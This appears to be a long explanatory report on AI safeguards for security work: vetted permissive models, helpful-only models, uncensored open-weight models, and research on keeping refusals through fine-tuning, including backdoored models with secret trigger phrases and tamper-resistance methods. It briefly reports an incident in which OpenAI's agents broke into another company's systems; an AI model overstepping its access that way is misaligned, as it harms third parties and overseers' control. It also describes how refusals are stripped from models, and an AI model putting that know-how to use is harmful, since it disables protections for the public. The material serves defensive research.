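Removing the filters made almost no difference, so nearly all the refusals on this test came from the model's own training. But OpenAI wrote the test and filled it with the most aggressive kinds of security work. Everyday tasks such as code review would probably show a smaller gap, and OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with the version without filters. The test also counts whether a model completes a request, which is a poor measure of answer quality.

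GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks, but worse on an open-ended search for flaws. OpenAI attributes the worse search result partly to shorter, less detailed reports.

A fourth model, GPT-6 Cyber, came out in November 2026. Shao reports that it does better than the general GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks, and that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Testers need this as much as they need fewer refusals, because the model must attack only the server they agreed to test.

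The experiments on insecure code suggest that training data for such models should also state the legitimate purpose of the work, to reduce the risk of broader misalignment.

### Vetting and monitoring

OpenAI limits its permissive models to people and organisations it has approved for authorised work. When the company expanded the scheme in April, individuals could verify their identity with a photo of a government-issued ID, according to Willison (2026). Approved users must also accept restrictions on what they use the model for, make legal attestations and let OpenAI monitor their accounts.

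Vetting is of little use if someone can steal an approved user's password. From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individual users of its most permissive security models to turn on protection against phishing. From 1 September, it required hardware security keys for every individual account in Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders.

Monitoring reduces customers' privacy. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit access to permissive models for customers whose data it does not retain, and for those who reach its models through another company's platform, where it knows less about who is asking and why. Anthropic introduced a similar policy in June, keeping all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, i-SCOOP reports. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the policy is meant to catch new kinds of attack and misuse spread over several requests, and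 to reduce false alarms. A bank that wants to test its own confidential systems has to decide whether it can let the provider keep this data.

OpenAI acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards carry extra risk, from misalignment as well as misuse. It advises customers to run security work in isolated environments, away from sensitive systems and the open internet, and to review what the model does. The advice followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems, although OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved.

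### Changing the filters instead

A company can also give different customers different filters without changing the model's weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that both use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

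Filters allow finer distinctions than this. i-SCOOP reported that Anthropic planned to give biology researchers a version of the earlier Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards. That version would keep the cybersecurity safeguards, which biology researchers have no obvious need to have removed.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber works similarly. Filters block vetted defenders less often when they analyse malicious software or check a repair, but OpenAI still blocks requests to steal passwords or attack other people's systems. Google has begun to offer vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cybersecurity guardrails, according to Shao.

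| | Separate fine-tuned model | Same model with different filters |
|---|---|---|
| Control | One set of trained refusals for everyone who uses it | Can vary by customer and subject |
| Trained refusals | Can remove them | Leaves them in place |
| Reversing the change | Withdraw the model or train it again | Turn the filter back on |
| If the weights leak | The copy already complies | The copy has no filter but keeps any trained refusals |

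Filters are easier to adjust and undo, and the company has only one model to test and maintain. But filters can't help a customer whose request the model itself refuses, as the 2.0% result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows. So a company that uses filters this way has to train its public model to be fairly willing to answer, and it relies mainly on the filter to stop misuse. If an attacker gets a request past the filter, the model may not have been trained to refuse it.

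A filter may also create a weakness by switching to a less capable model. paddo notes that in Anthropic's attack tests for the 5.1 models, every successful attack ran on the fallback model.

The comparison is less clear-cut if somebody steals the weights. A stolen copy of GPT-5.6 Sol would still refuse nearly all the requests in OpenAI's test, while a stolen GPT-5.6-Cyber would complete them. But trained refusals are easy to remove, so the thief might soon make Sol as permissive as Cyber. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so a stolen copy of the public model would already be as permissive as the restricted one.

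A stolen account is a smaller problem, because the provider can close it. Nobody can recall stolen weights.

OpenAI uses both methods. It offers GPT-5.6 Sol without its cybersecurity filters to most approved defenders, and reserves the fine-tuned security models for those who still get refusals in their authorised work.

### Helpful-only models for testing

Laboratories also build versions that refuse almost nothing and keep them for internal use. These helpful-only models let them measure what a model could do for somebody who had got past its refusals. A test of the ordinary model can't answer that, because its score mixes ability with willingness:

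share of dangerous tasks solved = share attempted × share of attempted tasks solved

Suppose a model attempts 2% of the tasks, refuses the rest, and solves 80% of those it attempts. It scores 1.6%. A model that attempts every task and solves only 1.6% of them gets the same score, although the first would be far more dangerous without its refusals. A helpful-only version of the first model would attempt every task and score about 80%, provided the tasks it used to refuse were no harder than the ones it attempted.

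A developer can make a helpful-only model by leaving out the safety training, as OpenAI did with the version of GPT-4o in its persona experiments, or by fine-tuning a finished model to comply. Helpful-only models can write examples of harmful text for training a filter, or play the attacker in a test of another model.

Tests of a helpful-only model can still understate the danger, because the fine-tuning that weakens its refusals can also damage its other abilities. An attacker might also teach the model new skills, which is why OpenAI trained copies of its open-weight models to be as dangerous as possible before it released the originals.

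### Altered open-weight models

Anyone can weaken the refusals of an open-weight model and share the result without asking its developer. People do this for several reasons, some of them similar to the laboratories' reasons. Researchers outside the big companies, for example, need models that don't refuse so they can measure dangerous abilities and study how refusals work. They can't alter GPT-5.6 or Claude, so they alter Llama or Qwen.

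Others object to what the original model refuses. Chinese models often decline to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, and these refusals protect the government more than the public. But a model altered to stop refusing may still repeat the official account if it learned that account in training.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026), found that Chinese models were the source of 1% of new altered models and copies in early 2024 and 55% by the second quarter of 2025. 10a Labs attributes the rise mainly to the popularity of Alibaba's Qwen models, though it could look like a protest against this censorship. One of the most prolific producers drew 61% of its source models from Chinese families, while others still worked mostly with Western ones.

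Privacy alone is a weaker reason, because an unaltered open-weight model on a laptop is just as private. It is a stronger reason for people who also run into refusals. A tester with a client's confidential code, for example, may not want the monitoring that comes with an official permissive model. An altered open-weight model avoids both the refusals and the monitoring.

#### How many there are

10a Labs searched the largest public site for sharing models and found 3,471 altered models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies of these models, or about 2.4 for each. Compression lets a model run on ordinary computers. Most people who make these copies don't alter models themselves.

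An average of 89 new originals appeared each month until software that automated the process came out in late 2025. The average then rose to about 338 a month, and the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

These figures are approximate because GPT-5 sorted the search results and no human checked its labels. The totals count published entries, and some entries may contain the same weights.

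An earlier count was much higher because it used a broader definition. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found 11,598 models without proper safeguards, of which 25 had more than a million downloads each. The most popular, with over 19 million, was an early base model from the French company Mistral. It had never had safeguards, so its downloads don't measure demand for altered models. They identified the models by tracing which ones derived from known unsafe models and data. They then tested 84 at random, and all lacked safeguards.

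Altered models don't necessarily answer everything. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj that profiled 8,608 altered models and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

#### What people use them for

10a Labs also found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended an altered model. General chatbots made up 37%, and security tools and document-processing programs 16% each. The classifier labeled 25% of the projects openly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud, hacking or writing malware. The other 75% could be used for either legitimate or harmful purposes.

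The 25% is a share of published projects, so it doesn't measure what share of users mean harm. One malicious project might have thousands of users or none. 10a Labs also looked only at public code, and criminals have good reason to keep their software private.

Lin and colleagues found 188 AI applications through web directories, 52 of which ran on models without safeguards. Uses of these 52 included erotic role-play, some of it involving children, and writing malicious code. The researchers also found 32 listings related to such models on three underground forums, where experienced users were teaching newcomers.

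Ease of use seems to matter more than the number of models available. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase sped up in mid-2025, at about the time altered models became easier to install on a personal computer and months before production of those models jumped.

#### Why removal doesn't work well

Deleting the original model does little once other people have copied it. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified had spread to five other platforms. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted, so acting against a few distributors would reach more of the supply than acting against the many producers. But one of those accounts has since disappeared from the main site, and copies of its models still circulate.

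For now, the small size of these models limits the harm they can do. About 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card, but far less capable than GPT-6 Cyber. That limit will weaken as small models improve, because people can alter each new release in the same way.

Models trained to refuse less also carry risks for people with harmless aims. Someone might build a public chatbot on one because it gave fewer irritating refusals in a trial. Unless the builder adds a filter, nothing will stop the chatbot from answering dangerous requests from unvetted users.

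## How can someone fine-tune a model and keep its refusals?

A developer with ordinary training data can often keep most of a model's refusals by checking the data, training a LoRA correction instead of all the weights, and mixing in a few hundred safety examples. If the refusals weaken anyway, training on a handful of safety examples afterwards may restore them. These methods are much less effective when the training data is harmful. Several also make the model refuse harmless requests or perform worse at its intended task, so the developer has to test for those problems too.

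### Checking the data

A small amount of harmful data can remove most of a model's refusals. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two small aligned models with LoRA on 5,000 examples. When all the examples came from Alpaca, the models still refused 95% and 99% of harmful requests. When 250 of the examples were harmful, they refused only 4% and 6%. Old chat logs and text copied from forums may contain such examples, so developers should check for them before training.

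Companies that run fine-tuning services can screen customers' data in the same way, but screening cannot catch everything. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), published by the UK AI Security Institute, found that data that looks harmless can still teach a model harmful behaviour. Providers therefore also have to test the finished model, as Qi and colleagues recommend.

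### Training fewer weights

LoRA is the easiest protection to adopt, because many developers already use it to save money. Guo and colleagues compared it with full fine-tuning on the Alpaca examples that had destroyed their models' refusals. They also tried ASAM, a form of full fine-tuning that looks for weights where small changes do little damage. Before each training step, ASAM shifts the weights slightly in the direction that most increases the penalty, calculates the correction there, and applies it to the original weights.

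The table shows harmful-answer rates. Before training, Llama's was 6.2% and Qwen's 7.3%.

| Method | Llama, 100 examples | Llama, 5,000 examples | Qwen, 100 examples | Qwen, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75.4% | 71.2% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% | 32.7% | 60.3% |
| LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

LoRA protected the refusals of both Llama and Qwen after 100 examples, but only Qwen's after 5,000. A LoRA correction starts at zero and grows during training, which may be why the damage to Llama took longer to appear. LoRA also preserved general knowledge far better than full fine-tuning did. After 5,000 examples, Llama scored 65.3% on MMLU with LoRA and 28.0% with full fine-tuning.

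Llama's 44.8% conflicts with the result from Li and colleagues, whose smaller Llama model refused 82% of harmful requests before LoRA training on 5,000 Alpaca examples and 95% after. They went through the data once, while Guo and colleagues went through it five times. The models and test requests also differed, so the number of passes may not be the reason. Still, a developer loses nothing by stopping training once the model's score on set-aside task examples stops improving. The smaller steps and larger batches that Kim and colleagues recommend are also worth trying.

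Extra safety training before fine-tuning had mixed results. Guo and colleagues also applied LoRA to their copies trained on 256 or about 10,000 extra safety examples. These copies all had perfect scores beforehand. After LoRA training on 100 Alpaca examples, the Llama copies answered 24.5% and 11.0% of harmful requests, compared with 2.4% for the model without extra safety training. After 5,000 examples, the Qwen copies answered 21.2% and 16.7%, compared with 9.1%. The extra training helped in some other comparisons, but a developer can't assume that a model with a perfect score before fine-tuning will keep more of its refusals.

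### Mixing in safety examples

Safety examples also help during fine-tuning, because they train the model to keep refusing while it learns the new task. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested how many are needed by training three base models on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples.

Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large reduction, which is 2.5% to 5% of the number of ordinary examples. Ordinary abilities hardly changed. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions, the smaller LLaMA model scored 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

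With 2,000 safety examples, the model also refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts, which included questions such as where to shoot a photo. The researchers suspect that the training data had too few harmless requests that sound dangerous. A developer can add some, each paired with a normal answer.

The wording of the safety examples also matters. Models that had learned to refuse harmful questions ("How do I…?") still complied fairly often with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to…"). Training on safety examples phrased as instructions, or on an equal mix of the two, worked better.

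These base models had not been trained to refuse, so the experiment is better evidence about teaching refusals than about preserving them. Qi and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which already refused harmful requests, and got weaker results.

| Training data | No safety examples | With safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 23.0%, with 100 added |
| Alpaca | 31.8% | 22.1%, with 1,000 added |

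One likely reason for the difference is the proportion of safety examples. They made up half the data in the first case but only about 2% in the second, because Alpaca has about 52,000 examples. In both cases the model still answered more than a fifth of harmful requests, so a model fine-tuned with safety examples still needs testing.

For a set of 10,000 ordinary examples, 300 safety examples would be a reasonable start. If the tuned model still answers too many harmful requests, the developer can train another version with 500 and check whether over-refusal has increased.

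### Penalising damage to refusals

A developer can add a second training penalty for changes that are likely to weaken refusals. *RefusalGuard* applies one to the model's activations. It works as follows:

1. Find a small set of directions in the original model's activations that are linked to refusing.
2. Freeze the model's weights and add small trainable modules that edit the activations at chosen layers.
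3. Train those modules on the new task, with an extra penalty whenever an edit changes the activations along the refusal directions.

In simplified form, training minimises

task penalty + λ × (size of the edit along the refusal directions)²

The number λ sets how strongly training protects refusals. Suppose an edit has a size of 3 along the refusal directions and 4 in other directions. The extra penalty is then λ × 3² = 9λ. The 4 adds nothing to the penalty, so the model remains free to learn in the other directions.

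In the paper's main test, models were trained on ten harmful examples. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B and show harmful-answer rates across three sets of requests and accuracy on school maths. Circuit Breaker and RepBend are earlier methods that also work on a model's activations.

| Method | Harmful-answer rate | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 69–75% | 76.0% |
| Circuit Breaker | 22–27% | 73.0% |
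| RepBend | 11–15% | 70.5% |
| RefusalGuard | 0.9–2.0% | 67.0% |

Each gain in safety lowered accuracy, and RefusalGuard's accuracy was 9 points below plain LoRA's. A general chatbot might still be worth deploying after such a loss, but a maths tutor might not.

The headline safety figures also call for some caution. *RefusalGuard* separately rates the harmfulness of each answer, and 21% to 33% of the protected Llama model's answers received the highest harm score. That is far below the 66% to 69% for plain LoRA, but it is hard to reconcile with a refusal rate of at least 98%. The harm judge may have misread some refusals, an error that Wan and colleagues found judges can make. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the evidence supports a large improvement over plain LoRA but not near-perfect protection.

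Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, designed a different penalty for providers of fine-tuning services. It acts on attention heads, the parts of a model that control how much each token draws on other tokens. Many heads put a large share of their attention on one token, often the first, even when it means little. For each head h, the researchers measure this share on harmful answers and on refusals:

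dₕ = share on harmful answers − share on refusals

During training, the method adds a penalty for every head whose dₕ is above zero. The provider therefore needs its own set of harmful requests, with both harmful answers and refusals, to calculate dₕ as training proceeds.

Surgery's harmful-answer rates were on average 5.5 to 11.4 percentage points lower than those of six other defences, with similar accuracy on the customer's task. The explanation for why it works is less convincing, because in one experiment, raising the harmful share of the data from zero to half increased the number of heads with a positive dₕ only from 553 to 580.

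### Repairing a model afterwards

A small number of safety examples can restore refusals lost by accident. Guo and colleagues took models that had lost their refusals after full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples and trained them on ten safety examples. The models' harmful-answer rates fell to zero. After fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

Ten examples in a separate final round worked better than the 1,000 that Qi and colleagues mixed into Alpaca. The models and tests differed, but the timing may also matter, because the final round contains no ordinary examples that could weaken refusals.

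The repair mostly preserved general abilities. The Llama copies tuned on 5,000 examples gained 0.4 to 2.1 points on MMLU, although one lost 10.6 points on BoolQ. Neither test measures over-refusal, and the harmful-answer rate doesn't either, since a model that refused every request would have a rate of zero. A developer who uses this repair should check that the model still answers harmless requests before releasing it.

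A company that downloads someone else's fine-tuned model may have neither the original data nor the time for more training. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, offer a repair that needs no further training. They compare the original aligned model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts to find a safety direction. They then make a small change to the weights that amplifies this direction:

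new output = old output + λ × (the part of the old output along the safety direction)

If that part has a size of 10 and λ is 0.2, the patch increases it to 12 and leaves the rest of the layer's output unchanged. The same patch can work on many models fine-tuned from the same original, and the company can remove it if it causes problems.

Han and Takahashi tested the patch on models from a public sharing site, using 15 benchmarks. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on four measures. Higher scores are better on all four, so a lower over-refusal score means the model wrongly refused more requests. The table shows the average change in points.

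| Fine-tuned models | Safety | Cyber misuse | Over-refusal | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Llama, 1B | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Four Qwen, 1.7B | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Four Llama, 8B | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Four Qwen, 27B | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

Before the patch, the small Llama models averaged 4.2 points below their original model, so the patch recovered about 55% of the loss. Three of the eight models became worse overall. For the largest models, the increase in over-refusal and the loss of ability outweighed the safety gains.

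RESTA, an older method, adds a stored set of weight changes that represents safety training. It produced the same average gain on the small Llama models. Its safety improvement was smaller, at 5.9 points, but it slightly reduced over-refusal. A company whose customers already complain about refusals might prefer it.

The size of these gains is uncertain because the three AI judges that scored the answers gave the same verdict on only 22.4% of them. Han and Takahashi used the majority verdict, but using a single judge could show a safety loss for the small models instead of a gain. They also warn that someone could use the same technique to weaken refusals, so they favour releasing the patches in stages.

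### Why one defence is rarely enough

A defence that works in its inventors' tests may do much worse in other tests. Li and colleagues used the same small models to test defences built for different stages of fine-tuning, and found that a defence built for one stage rarely stopped attacks from another.

SaLoRA aims to preserve refusals by keeping the LoRA correction away from directions in the weights that matter for safety. After training on Alpaca, the two models tested each refused 99% of harmful requests. When 5% of the training data was harmful, they refused only 16% and 12%, little better than the 4% and 6% with plain LoRA. SaLoRA may suit a developer worried about weakening refusals by accident, but it would not protect a service from a customer trying to remove them.

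Lisa, another defence, alternates between training on the customer's data and training on safety examples, while limiting how much the model's weights change. Its results varied greatly between papers. When about a tenth of the data was harmful, Liu and colleagues measured a harmful-answer rate of 14.8%. Li and colleagues measured 78.5% for a smaller Llama model, down from 89.0% without the defence. A provider can't tell from a published score how many harmful answers its own model will give.

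Repairs can also fail on a model with a backdoor, which refuses harmful requests normally unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. Li and colleagues tried to repair two such models by training them further on 50 refusals. With the phrase present, Qwen's harmful-answer rate fell from 56% to 6%, but Llama's rose from 82% to 88%. Without the phrase, neither model answered any of the harmful test requests before or after the repair, so both would have passed an ordinary refusal test.

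Another repair, Antidote, removes weights that it links to harmful answers. It cut one backdoored Llama model's rate of harmful answers to requests with the trigger phrase from 84% to 44%. But on a version without safety training, it raised that rate from 64% to 98%, and the model began to answer most harmful requests even without the phrase. Starting from the original developer's model is therefore safer than trying to repair a copy from an unknown source.

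Clean data, LoRA and safety examples are a sensible combination for an ordinary project because they address different problems. Nobody has shown that combining them gives the full benefit of each, so the fine-tuned model still needs to be tested.

### Testing before and after

The comparison should use the same requests, settings and judge for both models.

1. **Choose the tests before training.** Prepare harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and real examples of the task. Decide in advance how much change is acceptable on each.
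2. **Test harmful requests.** Cover several subjects and use both questions and instructions. Bianchi and colleagues found that even models without safety examples usually gave safe answers when asked for an opinion on a hateful claim, but would still follow an instruction to argue for it.
3. **Test over-refusal.** Han and Takahashi found that four fine-tuned Qwen models were on average about as safe as their original, but scored 20.1 points worse on over-refusal. A test of harmful requests alone would have missed the problem.
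4. **Test task quality.** Use examples that the model did not see in training, plus a few general tasks. Check that the original model's other useful abilities have survived.
5. **Read the answers that changed.** Some of the changes may be the judge's mistakes.

Comparing the models request by request gives a more precise result than comparing two percentages. Let b be the number of harmful requests that only the tuned model answers, c the number that only the original answers, and n the total. Then

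change in harmful-answer rate = (b − c) / n

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(b + c) / n

Suppose the original model answers 12 of 300 harmful requests and the tuned model answers 30, a rise of 6 percentage points. If the tuned model alone answers 22 of the requests (b) and the original alone answers 4 (c), the margin is about 3.3 points, so the rise is probably real. The same calculation works for over-refusal, with wrongful refusals of harmless requests in place of answers to harmful ones.

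If a model answers none of the n harmful requests in a test, it could still plausibly answer up to 3/n of similar requests, or about 1% for a test of 300 requests.

The pattern of results suggests what to change.

| Result after fine-tuning | What to try first |
|---|---|
| More harmful answers, but good task quality | More safety examples, or a short final round of them |
| More over-refusal | Fewer safety examples, and more harmless requests that sound dangerous |
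| More harmful answers and weaker general abilities | LoRA, smaller training steps or fewer passes |
| Good safety, but poor task quality | A weaker safety penalty, or better task examples |

The developer should repeat all three tests after any of these changes, because fixing one problem can make another worse.

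## Can an open-weight model be built to keep its safeguards?

Nobody has yet shown that an open-weight model's refusals can reliably survive a determined attempt to remove them. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data is harder to undo, because an attacker then has to teach the model something new. But this works only for some dangers, and it fails if someone puts the missing information in the prompt.

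Methods for preserving refusals during fine-tuning help only when the person doing the training wants to preserve them. Someone who has downloaded the weights can ignore these methods. They train the model on their own computer, so the original developer can't screen the data, monitor how people use the result or close an account. Withdrawing the model doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

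Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, distinguish between stopping ordinary users from weakening refusals by accident and stopping any attacker. The second goal is much harder because the safeguard has to withstand every change to the weights that someone might try. They recommend modest claims, like the ratings for household safes, one of which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. For an open-weight model, the equivalent is how much time, money and data an attack would take.

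### Training against simulated tampering

One strategy is to rehearse the attack before release. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced an early version called TAR, which works roughly like this:

1. Give the model an ordinary safeguard, such as training that scrambles its knowledge of a dangerous subject.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model as an attacker would.
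3. Measure how badly the safeguard failed in the copy.
4. Adjust the original model so that the safeguard would hold up better after that attack.
5. Repeat with other simulated attacks.

In words, training minimises

a × (average failure of the safeguard after a simulated attack) + b × (loss of ordinary ability)

The numbers a and b set the balance between the two aims. The first term scores the model as it would be after tampering, whereas ordinary safety training scores the model before any tampering.

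The team tested TAR on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, using multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. The table shows accuracy before and after up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Safeguard | Biosecurity questions, before attacks | Biosecurity questions, average after attacks | Other subjects, before attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
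| RMU, an earlier method | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

RMU's protection nearly disappeared under attack, while most of TAR's remained. But TAR lowered the model's score on other subjects by more than 12 points, and it was much less effective at preserving refusals. Averaged across five kinds of attack, the harmful-answer rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training.

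The protection of restricted knowledge was also less reliable than it looked. When Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the tests with small variations, attacks often recovered most of that knowledge. The protected model had become much less useful too. Its score on school maths fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and it often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". On two sets of harmful requests, it complied more often than the original model.

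*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) argues that earlier defences rehearsed attacks that were too short. Simulating a long attack before every adjustment would be too expensive, so its method, PATCHER, simulates one, records the total shift it caused in the weights, and reuses that shift for many steps of defensive training. Those steps minimise

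α × (penalty on safe answers after adding the shift) + (1 − α) × (penalty on safe answers without it)

With α at 0.5, the model has to give safe answers equally well with and without the simulated damage. Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 steps to 300 greatly improved protection, but more steps beyond that added little. Training took 2.25 hours, or 1.55 hours when the attack and defence ran in parallel on separate processors, compared with 1 hour for ordinary safety training.

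The main tests used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. The researchers attacked it with full fine-tuning on maths problems mixed with harmful examples from three collections. PATCHER's rehearsals had used other examples from the first collection. The table shows harmful-answer rates after these attacks, measured on requests from the 2023 benchmark by Qi, Zeng and colleagues.

| Source of the harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
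|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as in the rehearsals | 58.6% | 93.5% | 26.5% |
| Second collection | 66.6% | 91.0% | 47.8% |
| Third collection | 71.1% | 92.8% | 57.3% |

PATCHER cut the rate by more than half in the first row but by only about a fifth in the third, and a real attacker can choose unfamiliar data. Its protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. TAR's very poor scores call for some caution because the developers of a competing method ran that comparison on a different model.

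A defence against fine-tuning may not stop other kinds of attack. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, defeated published safeguards for open-weight models without fine-tuning.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The other strategy is to make sure the model never learns the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They used ordinary data for some and, for others, data filtered to remove documents related to dual-use biology, which can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subjects, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

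The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant scientific text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier defences had failed within a few hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a defence that developers add after pretraining.

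In 2023, fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. A model that refuses still has the relevant knowledge, so an attacker only has to change whether it answers, and a few examples of compliance carry over to requests on other subjects. Adding knowledge the model lacks takes more data, because ten examples can't cover the material in a biology course. The attacker has to find the right texts and train on enough of them.

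O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge from propensities, such as a tendency to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests. A model doesn't need rare facts to write an insult, and it can learn to comply from ordinary helpful answers. They tested another team's models, whose training data had been filtered for harmful content in general, and found that they were not consistently harder to alter than unfiltered models.

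#### When the prompt supplies the facts

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and put a scientific abstract containing the answer in each prompt. The filtered models then did well, as did the unfiltered one. Adding Circuit Breaking stopped this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

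The researchers note that a person who can search for the right passage may gain little from a model that repeats it. That is reassuring when the model supplies simple facts, but less so when a capable model can search by itself and explain how the results fit together.

#### How much protection is that?

Withstanding 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is a large improvement on earlier defences, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much training in absolute terms. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a forum post, estimates that the computing for that many steps costs about $200. Data may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing. The benchmark that supplied the training text and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and it covers only fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. An attacker might need experts to assemble more dangerous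 data.

Filtering may work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so an article on growing vegetables could stay in the data without its sentence about food poisoning. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about 1/30. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much fine-tuning data as it did after unlearning with RMU.

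They also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it barely knows. After refusal training, the model trained with medical tokens removed from its data refused medical questions about twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with whole medical documents removed did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

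Developers can also actively suppress a subject during pretraining. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) did this with medical text in a model with 1 billion weights. Fine-tuning that model to match an unfiltered one took more than 20 times as much data as when the medical text had only been filtered out.

Missing information may not fully explain the resistance in *Deep Ignorance*. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) rewrote some of an unfiltered model's weights in a form that left its answers unchanged. Under attack, this model learned more slowly than a filtered one, although it had lost no information. The arrangement of the weights can therefore slow an attack, and a different attack might avoid that obstacle. The number of training steps one kind of attack needs is thus weak evidence that a model lacks the information, though this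 doesn't show that filtering fails.

#### Which subjects can developers filter?

Filtering suits subjects whose dangerous material appears in recognisable documents that most users don't need. It is already common in specialised biology models. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and ESM3-open's developers left out many viral proteins.

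Computer security is a harder case, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an open question. Its review of earlier work found that filtering gives durable protection for whole fields of science or engineering but not for niche scientific topics, toxicity or refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that filtering huge datasets is expensive and error-prone, and can lower the quality of the remaining data.

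*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences but recommends combining it with others. For an open-weight model, though, attackers have found the other defences in the weights easier to remove.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers that can't prevent tampering can still test what it would make possible. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (July 2025) criticized leading developers of open-weight models because they did not appear to run thorough tests with the safeguards removed. The next month, OpenAI published such a test for its open-weight model gpt-oss.

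Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, asked how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed the attacker had expert staff and millions of dollars for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to remove refusals from the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, and to improve its skills in each field.

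OpenAI used the "High" level in its own safety framework as its standard. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's o3 model was below that level.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with o3 | Slightly better on one of OpenAI's tests, worse on the rest | Below o3 on every test where the scores differed |
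| Compared with other open-weight models | Usually the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains, partly because the model stopped refusing | Little or none |

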